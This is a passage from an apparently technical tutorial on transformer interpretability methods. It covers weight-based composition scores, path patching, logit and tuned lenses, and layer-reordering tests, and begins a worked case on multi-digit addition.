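In an untrained model of the same shape, about 2% of scores were above the chance range and about 2% were below it, as chance predicts, so training produces the overlap. After 1,000 training steps in Pythia-160m, 61% of the key scores and 73% of the query scores were above chance, and none were below. Scores below chance became common only later. In all seven fully trained models, value composition had more avoidant pairs than overlapping ones, and Wang does not settle why.

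Nearly every pair of heads differs from chance, so the difference is weak evidence about any particular pair, and these percentages don't mean that most heads form pipelines. Wang therefore used a stricter standard to draw a graph of GPT-2 small, comparing each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections.

The typical connection in the graph spans five layers. At least one connection was found in 6% of the pairs of heads in neighbouring layers, compared with 11–14% of the pairs seven or more layers apart. But the standard for counting a connection differs for each distance, so a higher rate doesn't mean that distant heads overlap more strongly in absolute terms. The overlap was clearest, relative to random rotation, between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later.

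A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of GPT-2's twelve layers. One would expect this if the model contained several pipelines side by side, but the boundaries are not sharp. The partition's modularity, which is zero when groups have no more internal links than expected by chance, was only 0.28.

One community of 30 heads contains all five known induction heads and two of the three main name movers. It also contains head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head with the highest key-composition score into each of those induction heads. Wang's procedure found these connections from the weights alone.

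### Removing a community

Wang then tested whether this community carries out in-context copying. The model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Wang measured copying by subtracting the loss on the copy from the loss on the first block, a difference of 12.4 in the intact model. Wang then replaced the attention-weighted values of the chosen heads with their averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

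| Heads removed | Number of heads | Copying advantage lost | Median loss with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and other members | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

With the whole community removed, the loss on the copy rose to almost the level of the first block, so the model had practically stopped copying. But the comparison of 94.7% with 1.9% slightly overstates how good the map is, because removing any set that includes the five induction heads does a lot of damage, and random sets rarely include them. The row with 25 heads is better evidence because it excludes the known induction heads, and removing those 25 still destroyed 72.9%.

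The smaller rows show that the early part of the circuit is redundant. Removing the previous-token head reduces performance by 1.9% and removing the other 24 heads reduces it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduces it by far more than the sum. Some of the 24 can probably supply what the previous-token head normally does. The model can therefore almost do without the previous-token head, even though it has the highest scores into all five induction heads.

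The replication in other models was uneven. In GPT-2 medium, the community accounted for 93.4% of copying, the five strongest induction heads for only 4.7%, and random sets for 2.0%. But in GPT-Neo, random sets of heads from the same layers accounted for 97.1%, so the 101.3% for its community is uninformative, as Wang acknowledges. The community in Pythia-2.8B contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to call a circuit.

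Wang also combined all the heads' weights to find two directions in the residual stream that many heads share and that carry position more than token identity. Deleting them reduced copying by 82–96% in six models. In the GPT-2 models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4, so the deletion was fairly targeted in the best cases. In the Pythia models, it rose by 8.1 to 9.7. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text, including copying.

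As Wang states, the map shows which connections are possible, not which ones the model uses. This is its largest limitation, and it applies to any method based on weights. On the inputs of interest, A may write nothing in the direction B reads from, or B may attend to positions where A wrote nothing useful. Composition scores are good for choosing which pairs to test, but testing them requires running the model.

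### Path patching

Path patching changes what one head passes to another and leaves the other routes alone. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced a version in 2022 for one sending head and one or more receiving heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of paths. For two heads A and B, the procedure is:

1. Choose an original input and a counterfactual one that differs in the information A may pass on. Run the model on both and save every component's output.
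2. Take the residual stream that B reads in the original run and swap only A's part of it. If $a$ is A's original output and $a'$ its counterfactual output, B now receives
$$x_B' = x_B - a + a'.$$
All components between A and B keep their original outputs.
3. Recompute B's output, using $x_B'$ for its queries, keys or values alone to test one kind of composition, or for all three.
4. Run the original input again with B's new output in place, let the components after B respond, and measure the logit difference.

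The drop in logit difference measures the connection's effect. Also holding everything after B fixed isolates the part of this effect that B passes directly to the output. Both measurements are useful, so researchers should state which one they used.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues justify the swap by giving each path its own copy of the input. A network with two components and a residual stream computes

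$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

Numbering the copies of $x$ turns this into

$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

Changing only $x_3$ tests whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$. Changing both $x_1$ and $x_3$ is ordinary patching of $f_0$, which mixes the direct effect of $f_0$ with its effect through $f_1$.

The counterfactual input determines what the test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, which the model usually completes with another number. Adding noise to the number in the input to head 6 in layer 5 lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%, but substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. The head seems to respond to the presence of a number rather than its value, so a study of how the model uses the value can leave this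 head out.

### Telling a chain from an AND

Removing A, B or both lowers the logit difference by 4 points in the previous section's chain. The same is true in that section's AND example, where a later neuron needs both outputs.

Suppose A writes nothing on the counterfactual input. In the chain, B cannot produce the answer without A's result, so the logit difference falls from 4 to 0, a loss of 4. In the AND, B doesn't use A's output, so it writes the same thing as before. A's output also still reaches the neuron, because path patching changed only the copy that B reads. The neuron therefore receives both signals, and the loss is 0.

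The same test separates a true backup from two heads joined by an OR. A backup that receives the message without A's contribution becomes active even though A is still working, so the logit difference rises from 4 to 8, a loss of −4. With an OR, the logit difference stays at 4. Taking the absolute value of the loss too early would therefore make a backup look like the second stage of a chain.

Patching between two heads in the same layer is a useful check on the code, because any effect means the experiment contains a bug.

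### How much of an effect passes through later components?

A's *total effect* is the drop in logit difference after replacing its output and letting everything later respond. Its *direct effect* is the drop after changing only A's own term in the final sum. The *mediated share* is the part that passes through later heads or feed-forward layers:

$$\text{mediated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

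Suppose A's total effect is 3 and its direct effect is 1. The mediated share is $1 - 1/3$, or two thirds, so 2 of the 3 points depend on later components, though the share doesn't identify which ones. If patching only the path from A to B lowers the metric by 1.5, B probably accounts for most of the indirect effect, and the other 0.5 must come from elsewhere. A head that contributes only through later heads, like the previous-token head in the minimal induction circuit, has a mediated share of 1.

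The word "share" is misleading when later components offset A's effect. For the three primary name movers of Gong and colleagues, the direct effect is 2.52 but the total effect after self-repair is only 0.28, so the formula gives a mediated share of −8. Opposing routes can also cancel. If A has a direct effect of 1, an effect of 2 through B and an effect of −2 through C, the share is zero despite two strong connections. It is safer to report the direct and total effects, and to calculate the ratio only when the total is well away from zero.

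In their work on path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report a similar-looking number, the *proportion explained*. It measures how well the model's behaviour is preserved when only a chosen set of paths receives the original input, by comparing the remaining error with the error when none of the paths under study receives it. It is a score for a whole explanation and cannot be converted into a head's mediated share.

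### How complete is the induction story?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the minimal induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Using ordinary web text, they let the induction heads receive information from the original text only through the three routes in the minimal account: keys from the previous-token head, and queries and values directly from the tokens. All other input to these heads came from a different text.

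The minimal account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. The researchers then added routes in stages:

| Routes added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| None (minimal circuit) | 28.2% |
| The relevant tokens, also read through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Several recent tokens, for matching longer patterns | 55.2% |
| A token's own identity, as input to one head's keys | 73.5% |

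The last addition accounts for a second behavior of one of the heads, which raises the probability of words that have appeared before, whether or not the preceding word matches. On passages where this behavior helps, the third version of the explanation left about 54% of the effect unexplained, compared with 24% on passages where induction helps.

The low score for the minimal circuit does not refute the pipeline, because the test covers everything the two heads do on web text and counts any change in loss, up or down, as an error. The score does show that a real connection can supply only a modest part of what the receiving head uses. Other first-layer heads supplied some of the missing information, as the corrected composition diagram of Elhage and colleagues would suggest.

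The method also tests whether a set of paths is sufficient to reproduce the result, but not whether it includes every path that contributes. In a model that takes a majority vote among identical heads, any majority of them reproduces the result perfectly. A pseudo-ensemble could therefore look like a small circuit that omits nearly half of its heads.

### Later versions and their shortcuts

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three kinds of composition to test. Running the model separately for every test becomes expensive as models grow. *APP* (2025), short for Accelerated Path Patching, adds task-specific pruning to make the search faster. Another approach, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes its score as a dot product, which for a connection from A to B is

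$$(a' - a) \cdot \nabla_{x_B} M,$$

where $M$ is the measure of performance and the gradient shows how a small change in B's input would affect it. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), gradient-based patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The gradient estimate is poor when the effect of a small change doesn't predict the effect of a large one. If B puts 99% of its attention on one position, the slope of that weight with respect to its score is $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50% attention. The gradient would make the key look unimportant, although removing the match completely could move all the attention elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues warn of this problem for induction heads, which often attend with high confidence. Gradient scores, like composition scores, are therefore best used to shortlist pairs of heads, with the full procedure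 used to confirm the important ones.

Researchers also use the name "path patching" for interventions that hold fewer components fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) corrupts the sending head, records the receiving head's changed output, and puts that output into a clean run. If the components between the two heads can respond to the corruption, the result includes every route from sender to receiver. That is reasonable to measure, but it shows only that the receiver depends on the sender, not that it reads the sender's output directly.

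Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied path patching to a physics model with 16 heads in four layers. The model classifies jets (sprays of particles from a collider) by whether they came from a top quark. They describe a circuit of six heads: a main source, a secondary source, three relays and a readout head.

Their evidence for a pipeline is weaker than the labels suggest. They measure a connection by the length of the change in the receiving head's output, without checking whether that change affects the classification. Their "direct effect" also differs from the one defined above. It measures how much of the original result returns when they put one head's clean output into a corrupted run, and the definition doesn't hold later heads fixed. The six heads recovered 97.3% of the full model's AUC, but about 4% of random six-head sets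 did better, and guessing alone gives half the maximum AUC.

The choice of corruption also made the direct effects harder to interpret. Rai and Ganguly replaced particles in top-quark jets with particles from a sample in which half of the jets were also top-quark jets. The corrupted jets looked slightly more like top quarks than the originals did. This reversed the sign of the total difference by which they divide, so a negative direct effect means the head's clean output raised the top-quark score. Checking that the corruption changes the answer in the expected direction would avoid such confusion.

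### What can go wrong

If head A affects head B only through neurons in a feed-forward layer, holding that layer fixed makes the heads appear unconnected. Repeating the test with the feed-forward layers between A and B free to change can reveal the connection. If patching reduces performance by 0.5 with those layers fixed and by 2.5 with them free, most of the information travels through them. The possible routes depend on the model's design. In GPT-2, a head can send output to the feed-forward layer in its own block, but Pythia runs the two in parallel, so it has no such connection.

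Feed-forward routes matter even for induction, which relies mostly on attention heads. Wang ranked GPT-2's neurons by their composition scores into the induction heads and replaced the outputs of the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, with their averages. This reduced copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Replacing only the top 100 reduced copying by less than 1%, so no small group of neurons carries the information.

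Normalisation can make two heads appear connected when they are not. Suppose B reads a direction in which the residual stream has a value of 3, and A writes 4 in a perpendicular direction that B does not read. The vector's length is 5, so after division by the length B reads 0.6. Replacing A's output with zero shortens the vector to 3, and B now reads 1. B's input has risen by two thirds, although B does not use A's output. Repeating the test with B's normalisation factor held at its original value removes this effect. Normalisation affects composition scores less, because it rescales everything B reads at a given position by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of writers unchanged.

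A connection may matter on only some inputs, so its effect, like an interaction, needs to be examined prompt by prompt. If cutting it lowers performance by 4 points on 5% of prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average drop is only 0.2 points, which is easy to dismiss. A zero effect is also uninformative if A had the same output on the original and counterfactual inputs, since the swap then changed nothing. Recording the size of $a' - a$ identifies these cases.

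The effects of cutting connections separately don't always add up to the effect of cutting them together. If an induction head needs only one of two previous-token heads, cutting one connection has no effect, but cutting both may stop the induction head from working. Wang's removals suggest that GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. The separate effects can also add up to more than the joint effect, even within a single connection. Suppose A supplies both B's query and its key, and their product contributes 1 to the attention score. Replacing either with zero removes the whole contribution, so the two separate losses add up to 2, but replacing both removes only 1. The connections into an important head therefore need testing in groups as well as one at a time, just as the heads themselves do.

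## Assigning roles to layers and testing for refinement

Path patching can show that one head uses another's output, but not what that output means. To describe a model as a pipeline, researchers also have to say what each stage computes. Refinement has to be tested separately, because a model's answer can improve steadily from layer to layer even if no layer uses the answer produced by earlier layers.

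### Giving a layer a role

Suppose a prompt defines two functions by listing their values, and then asks for $g(f(3))$. Here $f$ sends 3 to 7 and $g$ sends 7 to 2, so the answer is 2. A researcher who suspects that a certain layer computes the intermediate value can test this in four steps:

1. State the quantity, $z = f(3)$, and the position where it should appear, before looking at any activations.
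2. At each layer, train a linear probe to read $z$ from the residual stream at that position. The probe computes a score $w_k \cdot x_l + b_k$ for each possible value $k$ and picks the highest. The layer where its accuracy on new prompts first rises is the candidate.
3. Run another prompt that has a different input but the same $z$, and copy its activation into the original run at that layer and position. The answer should stay 2.
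4. Repeat this with a prompt in which $z$ is 5. If the original prompt's $g$ sends 5 to 9, the answer should change to 9.

The fourth step works best if the other prompt's own answer is different, say 4. An output of 2 then means the swap had no effect, and 9 means the model used the new intermediate value. An output of 4 means the activation already contained the other prompt's final answer, so the chosen layer is too late to be the first stage. The same procedure suits path finding in a tree, where a model can take one step per layer.

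The probe alone is weak evidence because it can read quantities that the model never uses or that no layer has computed. Suppose the embeddings store $u$ and $v$, the two independent signs from the correlation example, in separate directions. A linear probe can read $u + v$ before the first layer by adding the two directions. It can't read the product $uv$, which is uncorrelated with both $u$ and $v$, until some layer has combined them. Probing for a first appearance therefore makes most sense for quantities that are not linear functions of the input. Even then, the layer where the quantity first appears may only have copied it from another position, where an earlier layer computed it.

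Probes also overfit easily. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 examples, including a random one. Accuracy should therefore be measured on held-out prompts and compared with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, which gives a chance baseline.

A swap that copies the whole residual stream at a position moves everything stored there, so it tests the layer's state and not a particular head. Testing one head requires copying only that head's output. A swap with no effect doesn't rule out the proposed role, since other heads may hold copies of the same value, or later layers may have read it already.

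### How long the information stays in use

The last layer at which a swap still affects the output is also informative. Csordás and colleagues looked for this layer in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and measuring how much the output changed. In a multi-step arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the steps one after another, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until later layers.

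To check this on more problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. The score, calculated from 20 examples per level, did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in a question. This is evidence against a pipeline that gets longer for harder problems, though a pipeline of the same length for every problem would give the same result. The architecture does allow depth use to grow, since models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps.

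### A role in a production model

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for examining attention heads and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. They proposed that one head in the middle layers attends between places that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, compared with 20% expected by chance.

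Luger and colleagues then returned to a puzzling example in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly (0.87) from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced this attention to 0.08, as the proposed role predicts. But when they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median was only 0.27, so most of the original attention depended on something more specific than a mismatch of countries. They consider their account of the head incomplete.

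Two heads also seem to form a pipeline on this passage. The earlier head attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote information about Zambia at the position of "a", where the later head could use it to compute its keys. Luger and colleagues inferred this from the attention and the weights. The natural next test would be to cut the connection between the two heads, which they did not do.

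### Reading the answer at each layer

If the quantity of interest is the answer itself, the model's own output matrix can replace the trained probe. This method is called the *logit lens*, after a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. It takes the residual stream after layer $l$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}(x_l)\big).$$

$\text{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and the rows of $W_U$ are the vectors $u_t$ that turn the residual stream into token scores. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer $l$. With the normalisation scale held fixed, each layer changes the logit difference by the sum of its components' direct effects.

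Csordás and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer's prediction with the final one. They measured KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, and how many of the five most likely tokens the two predictions shared. From about the middle of the model, the divergence fell and the overlap rose sharply.

The lens can miss an answer that the model stores in directions its output matrix does not read. It will also usually miss a pipeline's intermediate results, since these are not meant for the output. The *tuned lens* addresses the first problem by training a separate linear map for each layer to predict the final output. But like a probe, the trained map can extract an answer that the model has not yet used.

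*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) used a tuned lens on ESM2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, and found that the readings moved gradually towards the final prediction. The paper concludes that late layers mostly adjust the model's confidence rather than change its top choice. But in the larger models, agreement with the final top choice rose most in the last layers, so the top choice in the readings was often still changing there.

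### Why a better answer does not prove refinement

Suppose that each of six layers adds an independent vote to the logit difference. The votes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the model is right if the total is positive. After $n$ layers the total has a mean of $n$ and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{n}$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{n}{2\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

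where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 69% after one layer, 84% after four and 89% after six. The logit lens would show an answer that gets better with depth, although no layer reads another's vote.

Individual readings can't settle the matter either. Take three layers that bring the logit difference from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7. In one model, the layers add 4, 2 and 1 whatever the others do. In another, each layer reads the current value and closes half of the remaining distance to 8. The lens gives identical readings for both models, but they respond differently to interventions:

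| Intervention | Independent additions | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Remove layer 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Remove layers 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reverse the order | 7 | 7 |
| Run all three on the same input and add the results | 7 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |

Removing layer 1 from the refining model reduces the total by only 1, even though the layer contributed 4, because the later layers increase their contributions. Removing layers 1 and 2 together reduces it by 3, more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. The test for refinement therefore checks whether later layers' contributions change when an earlier layer is removed, and whether that change makes up for the missing contribution.

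### Measuring the later layers' response

Csordás and colleagues measure the response as follows. Let $g_l$ be what layer $l$ adds in the normal run and $\bar g_l$ what it adds when the model skips an earlier layer. The relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert g_l - \bar g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_l \rVert}.$$

For layer 2 in the example, removing layer 1 gives 0 in the independent model and 1 in the refining one, since the contribution doubles from 2 to 4. But it would also be 1 in a pipeline whose second layer stops contributing without the first. The direction of the change separates these cases:

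$$(u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot (\bar g_l - g_l).$$

A positive value means that layer $l$ now contributes more to the correct answer, as expected under refinement, while a negative value means that the layer has lost input it depended on. As with heads, part of the change can come from normalisation, so it is worth repeating the measurement with the normalisation scale held fixed.

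The relative change also includes indirect effects, because skipping layer 5 alters layer 6, which alters layer 7. Csordás and colleagues therefore also removed a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, leaving everything in between unchanged. This is the whole-layer counterpart of path patching, and *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) calls the resulting change a local effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers with strong local effects on each other were not always close together.

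As noted earlier, skipping a layer in the second half of that model had little effect on what later layers contributed. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect on the positions after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The model therefore rarely uses what late layers write at one position when it processes later ones.

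They describe the second half as refining the output distribution, which fits what the lens shows. But refinement in the stricter sense requires later layers to respond to earlier ones, and these layers respond only weakly, much like the independent votes above. Most of the results come from ten mathematics problems, and the layers may respond more or less strongly in other kinds of text.

Siji and colleagues repeated the skipping test on seven families of protein models and found the same weak response in late layers, except in ESM3, where skipping early layers had the weakest effects. Even this broad pattern doesn't necessarily carry over from one model to another.

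### Removing several layers

Another check is to remove several layers together and compare the rise in loss with the sum of the rises from removing each alone. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint that mainly compares ways of testing layers, reports perplexities for GPT-2 Medium that can be converted to loss by taking the natural logarithm. Removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised the loss by 0.050, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, which adds up to about 0.165. Removing all three raised it by 0.201. This superadditive result fits refinement, but it also fits the ordinary self-repair seen between heads.

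*Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite for neighbouring layers. The study's model runs some of its layers a second time, and the experiment removed only what they wrote on the second pass. The losses are in thousandths of a nat per token.

| Layers removed | Sum of three single removals | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
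| 8, 12 and 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 |

Removing layers 7 to 9 together did slightly less damage than removing one of them did on average (8.07 against 8.22). Keeping only part of the group seems to be worse than removing all of it, perhaps because the remaining layers write something harmful when a neighbour is missing. This fits a short pipeline better than refinement. For the spaced layers, the damage from removing them together almost exactly equals the sum of the damage from removing each alone, so on this measure they behave like independent contributors. The first pass stayed intact throughout, so the finding applies to repeated layers and may not hold for an ordinary model.

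### Skipping, swapping and running layers side by side

Rearranging whole layers is a cheap way to look for dependence. For two neighbouring layers $i$ and $j$, Kim and Lim's term $\delta_{ij}$, the change in layer $j$'s contribution due to layer $i$, shows what each rearrangement tests:

| Arrangement | Output |
|---|---|
| Normal order | $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x) + \delta_{ij}(x)$ |
| Skip layer $i$ | $x + g_j(x)$ |
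| Swap the two layers | $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x) + \delta_{ji}(x)$ |
| Side by side | $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$ |

Running two layers in parallel removes the dependence between them but keeps both contributions, so it is the most direct of these tests. Skipping a layer also removes that layer's own contribution, so the test can't separate the two effects. Swapping two layers is harmless whenever $\delta_{ij}$ and $\delta_{ji}$ are equal, even if both are large. For example, the layers in the refining model above can run in any order without changing the result, although every contribution depends on the one before it.

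Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried all of these rearrangements on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B without retraining it. The first and last few layers were fragile, but performance fell gradually as they skipped, reversed or shuffled more of the middle ones. Shuffling did the least harm, followed by reversing and then skipping. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did by far the most harm, so the middle layers do not all repeat the same refining step.

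Running the middle layers side by side lowered scores gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where they fell more steeply. In one example, the rearranged model set up the right calculations but gave 50.50 for three times 16.50 instead of 49.50. Sun and colleagues interpret the steeper losses in mathematics and reasoning as a sign that these tasks depend more on the order of the layers. Reordering also hurt Pythia-6.9B's performance more than that of Llama 2 or Mistral.

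In another experiment, they ran the middle layers in parallel, averaged the outputs, and fed the average back into the same layers several times. This worked better than a single pass, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They had expected an improvement if some layers contribute only after seeing another layer's output. The result is less informative than it seems, because averaging $M$ independent votes divides their sum by $M$, and $M$ repetitions restore it. In the three-layer example, three repetitions bring both the independent model and the refining model back to exactly 7.

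*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by adding the contributions instead of averaging them. It also used Llama 2 7B, which had a perplexity of 6.2 on its test text.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Shuffle layers 15 to 25 | 9.1 |
| Run layers 17 to 27 side by side | 9.3 |
| Run layers 4 to 29 in side-by-side pairs | 9.1 |

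Running layers 17 to 27 side by side raised perplexity by 3.1 points, or 50%, which is an increase of about 0.41 in the loss. The model still works, which would be surprising if each of those layers needed the previous one's result, but an increase this large means the connections between them clearly do something. The result for pairs is less impressive than its 26 layers suggest, because it cuts only 13 of the 325 connections among them. Each pair still receives everything that earlier pairs wrote.

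### Different tests, different verdicts

Garcia compares two tests of whether layers are equivalent. *Replacement* overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's, while *interchange* swaps two layers. Both tests measure the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. Garcia then uses each measure to choose three layers to remove.

| Model | Chosen by replacement | Chosen by interchange | Random choice |
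|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +48.1% | +10.2% | +17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.1% | +40.3% | +40.4% |

The percentages are rises in perplexity. In Qwen3-8B, the set of layers chosen by replacement was much worse than the one chosen by interchange, and much worse even than the random set. The 10.2% comes from a version of the interchange method that picked layers from within one cluster. A version that spread its choices out gave 15.3%, only slightly better than random. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods tied. Both were clearly better than the random set for one and five layers, but neither was for three.

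Different interventions can give opposite results about whether two layers are redundant. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 were the most similar pair by replacement, and removing layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, but averaging the two layers' weights raised it by 677%. Reports that layers are "redundant" should therefore specify the intervention.

If two layers can be swapped, the change each causes in the other's contribution must have a similar effect on the output, but that effect need not be small. Swapping therefore doesn't prove Garcia's claim that each layer's contribution is almost independent of the other's. Running the layers in parallel, so that neither receives the other's output, would test the claim directly.

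### From layers to heads

A model that tolerates reordering may still contain pipelines of heads. Disrupting a circuit that matters on only a few tokens barely changes the average loss, and nobody would notice so small an effect in a test that already raises perplexity from 6.2 to 9. Measuring the loss on specific tasks, such as repeated text and arithmetic, is more likely to reveal such a circuit.

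Many rearrangements also leave most connections in place. Swapping two neighbouring layers changes the order of only that pair, so a head that reads from five layers back still gets its input. A random shuffle reverses the order of half the pairs on average, and running the layers backwards reverses all of them.

Strong damage is equally hard to trace to particular heads. The broken connection may be between feed-forward layers, or the layers may fail because their inputs are unlike any in training. A more precise version of the side-by-side test takes only one head and removes the outputs of the few layers before it from its input. This is path patching with many senders and one receiver. If it has an effect, the senders can be tested separately.

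### Heads with several jobs

All these tests treat a head as one unit, but a head can do unrelated things on different inputs. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues examined an early head that earlier work had linked to tracking the width of a line of text. It does at least three jobs:

- From a newline, it attends to a previous newline, which helps the model compute the line's width.
- In a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
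- In a long word that takes up several tokens, it attends from a later part to an earlier one.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs, but the description of the second job was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not found this limit in their earlier analysis of examples.

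The same head can probably be part of a pipeline for one job and work almost independently for another. For line width, this head uses the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer. For years, its attention seems to depend mainly on the identity of the two tokens, which is available from the embeddings. Averaging over ordinary text would mix the two cases, so each node in a dependency graph should be a head doing a particular job, with its own set of inputs.

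A head that appears to do several jobs may also be doing only one. Another head in the same model helped select answers to multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow a dialogue. Different features were active in each case, but the head always seemed to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant. Its activations formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head probably does one general job, though they have examined only a handful of examples.

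### Jobs spread over several heads

Conversely, several heads may together do a job that none of them appears to do alone. This differs from a pseudo-ensemble, in which each head solves the whole subtask. Possible examples in small models include the pair of heads that handle even and odd distances in the Mess3 task, and the two failed counting heads that were informative only together. Luger and colleagues suspect that large language models spread jobs in this way, but they know of no confirmed example.

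If several heads share a job, probing one head's output may find nothing, and swapping that output may have little effect. Researchers can guard against this by probing the joined outputs of several heads and swapping them together. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of heads, so researchers need some other clue to choose which groups to test, such as which heads attend between the same tokens.

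### Roles that change during training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed how heads acquire their jobs in a two-layer attention-only model. Their measure estimates how complex a head is by varying its weights slightly while keeping the rest of the model fixed:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big).$$

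Here $w^*$ is the head's current weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and the average is over nearby weights $w$, with low-loss weights counting more. The factor $n\beta$ scales the result. A low result means many small changes to the head raise the loss only slightly, which tends to be true of heads that follow a simple rule.

The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues clustered the curves by shape, the groups matched the types they had assigned based on the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common token sequences. The estimates are more reliable for ranking heads than for giving exact values, since nobody knows the true values for a transformer.

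Some of the heads in the first layer also changed roles. At first, the memorising heads in both layers learned simple sequences independently. Later, those in the first layer lost some of these sequences and began to supply information to the second, so parallel streams partly turned into a pipeline. The main evidence comes from a second-layer head that matches brackets. With nested brackets, replacing the input it received from the first-layer memorising heads with average values increased the loss. This effect appeared at about the point in training when the other measurements suggested a change of role. With brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. A role found at one checkpoint should therefore be tested again at later ones, using inputs that require the proposed connection and similar inputs that do not.

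## A worked case in multi-digit addition

Each pair of digits in an addition problem can be summed without knowing the others, which seems to suit parallel streams. Carries complicate this because they can run across several columns. Researchers have applied many of the tests described so far to small transformers trained on addition, and the results differ across parts of the computation.

### The sum by hand

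Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that comes into it, with $c_0 = 0$. The answer digit is

$$y_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10,$$

and the column passes on a carry, $c_{i+1} = 1$, if $s_i + c_i \ge 10$. For 55555 + 44448 this gives:

| Column | Digit sum | Carry in | Answer digit | Input digits that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
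| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Thousands | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Leading digit | none | 1 | 1 | 10 |

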